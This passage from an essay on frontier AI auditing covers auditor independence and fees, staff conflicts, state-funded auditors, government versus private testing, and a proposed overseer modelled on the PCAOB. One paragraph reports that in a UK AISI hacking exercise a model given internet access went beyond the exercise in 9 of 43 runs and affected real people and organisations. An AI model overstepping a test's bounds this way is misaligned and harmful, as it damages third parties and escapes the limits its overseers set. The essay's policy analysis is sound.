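Gyges's best objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR's staff know this, and so does any other evaluator who hopes to be invited. An auditor in this position can be less useful without lying. It might give the company the benefit of the doubt on a close question, or spend its limited time on something less contentious.

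Paying auditors in cash creates the same pressure. Frontier AI is cheap to audit because few companies develop it, but this also makes it hard for auditors to be independent. Regulators in other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. If an auditor worked only for frontier developers and they all paid equally, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, or ten to stay at 10%. There are hardly that many frontier developers, and they would all have to use the same auditor. If two firms split five developers between them, each developer would provide a third or half of its auditor's fees.

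*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit for AI may need to be higher, or that auditors could also take other clients. But other business can create new conflicts. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit, which gave Andersen a second reason to keep its client happy. Anthropic is also using Accenture, a large consultancy, as an evaluator. Any consultancy that earns money installing a developer's models for its own customers would have a similar conflict.

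People also move between developers and auditors, because so few understand the technology. The proposal would require waiting periods for staff who move in either direction and bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. Where a long waiting period would leave too few experts, it would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. This compromise is sensible, but several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could be hired as auditors, so they have a stake in the outcome.

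Illinois could solve the payment problem fairly simply. The state can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. It could use a similar charge to pay the auditors, choose them itself from an approved list and appoint each for several years. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer replace an auditor they disliked.

### Governments as auditors

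Governments don't depend on developers for fees, and they know things about attackers that private auditors don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* credits the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. But it recommends that private firms do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Another reason it gives is to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. The secret American framework of 2026 and the administration's attempt to delay British testing make that concern more convincing than it may have looked in January.

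A government tester can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Private testers can cause harm too. A private evaluation partner built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anyone who tests a dangerous model needs to contain it as carefully as its developer should.

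Auditors are also attractive targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, and in May probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near misses. But a single breach of an auditor that holds secrets from four developers could expose all of them, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developers' premises.

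Government institutes are best suited to testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack abilities, where classified knowledge helps most. Checking hundreds of a company's internal decisions is closer to ordinary auditing, and private firms can probably do it better if someone supervises them.

### An overseer for the auditors

In 2002, after Enron and other scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It sets their standards, inspects their work and can bar firms that audit badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit body for AI, whose standards the government would approve. According to DLA Piper, a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

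An overseer would reduce the pressure on auditors to please their clients, because a lenient auditor would risk losing its licence. The overseer could read full reports that the public can't see and compare how strictly different auditors treat the same kind of evidence. It could also notice if a developer kept changing auditors to find an agreeable one.

Financial auditing gives reason not to expect too much from audits of AI developers, even if a public body oversees the auditors. Germany already had such a body when Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. Its auditor had approved the accounts for years. An overseer mostly inspects audits after they are finished, and it can make auditors so anxious about procedure that they complete every form but miss the fraud. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit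 rules out fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

Wirecard's missing money also shows why it matters what an auditor takes on trust. A company document saying it has money in the bank is much weaker evidence than confirmation from the bank. An AAL-1 auditor of an AI developer mostly has the company's documents. An overseer could require every report to state its assurance level and list what the auditor took on trust, so that readers don't mistake three weeks of remote testing for an inspection of the whole company. If a company refused the access needed to check a claim without a good reason, the auditor should have to report that it could not vouch for the claim, as financial auditors do.

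Illinois could add much of this before its first audits in 2028. A short amendment would be enough to give the attorney general the full reports. To inspect the auditors' work, the state would have to compete with developers and auditors for a small pool of specialists, so a shared federal body makes more sense than one in each state.
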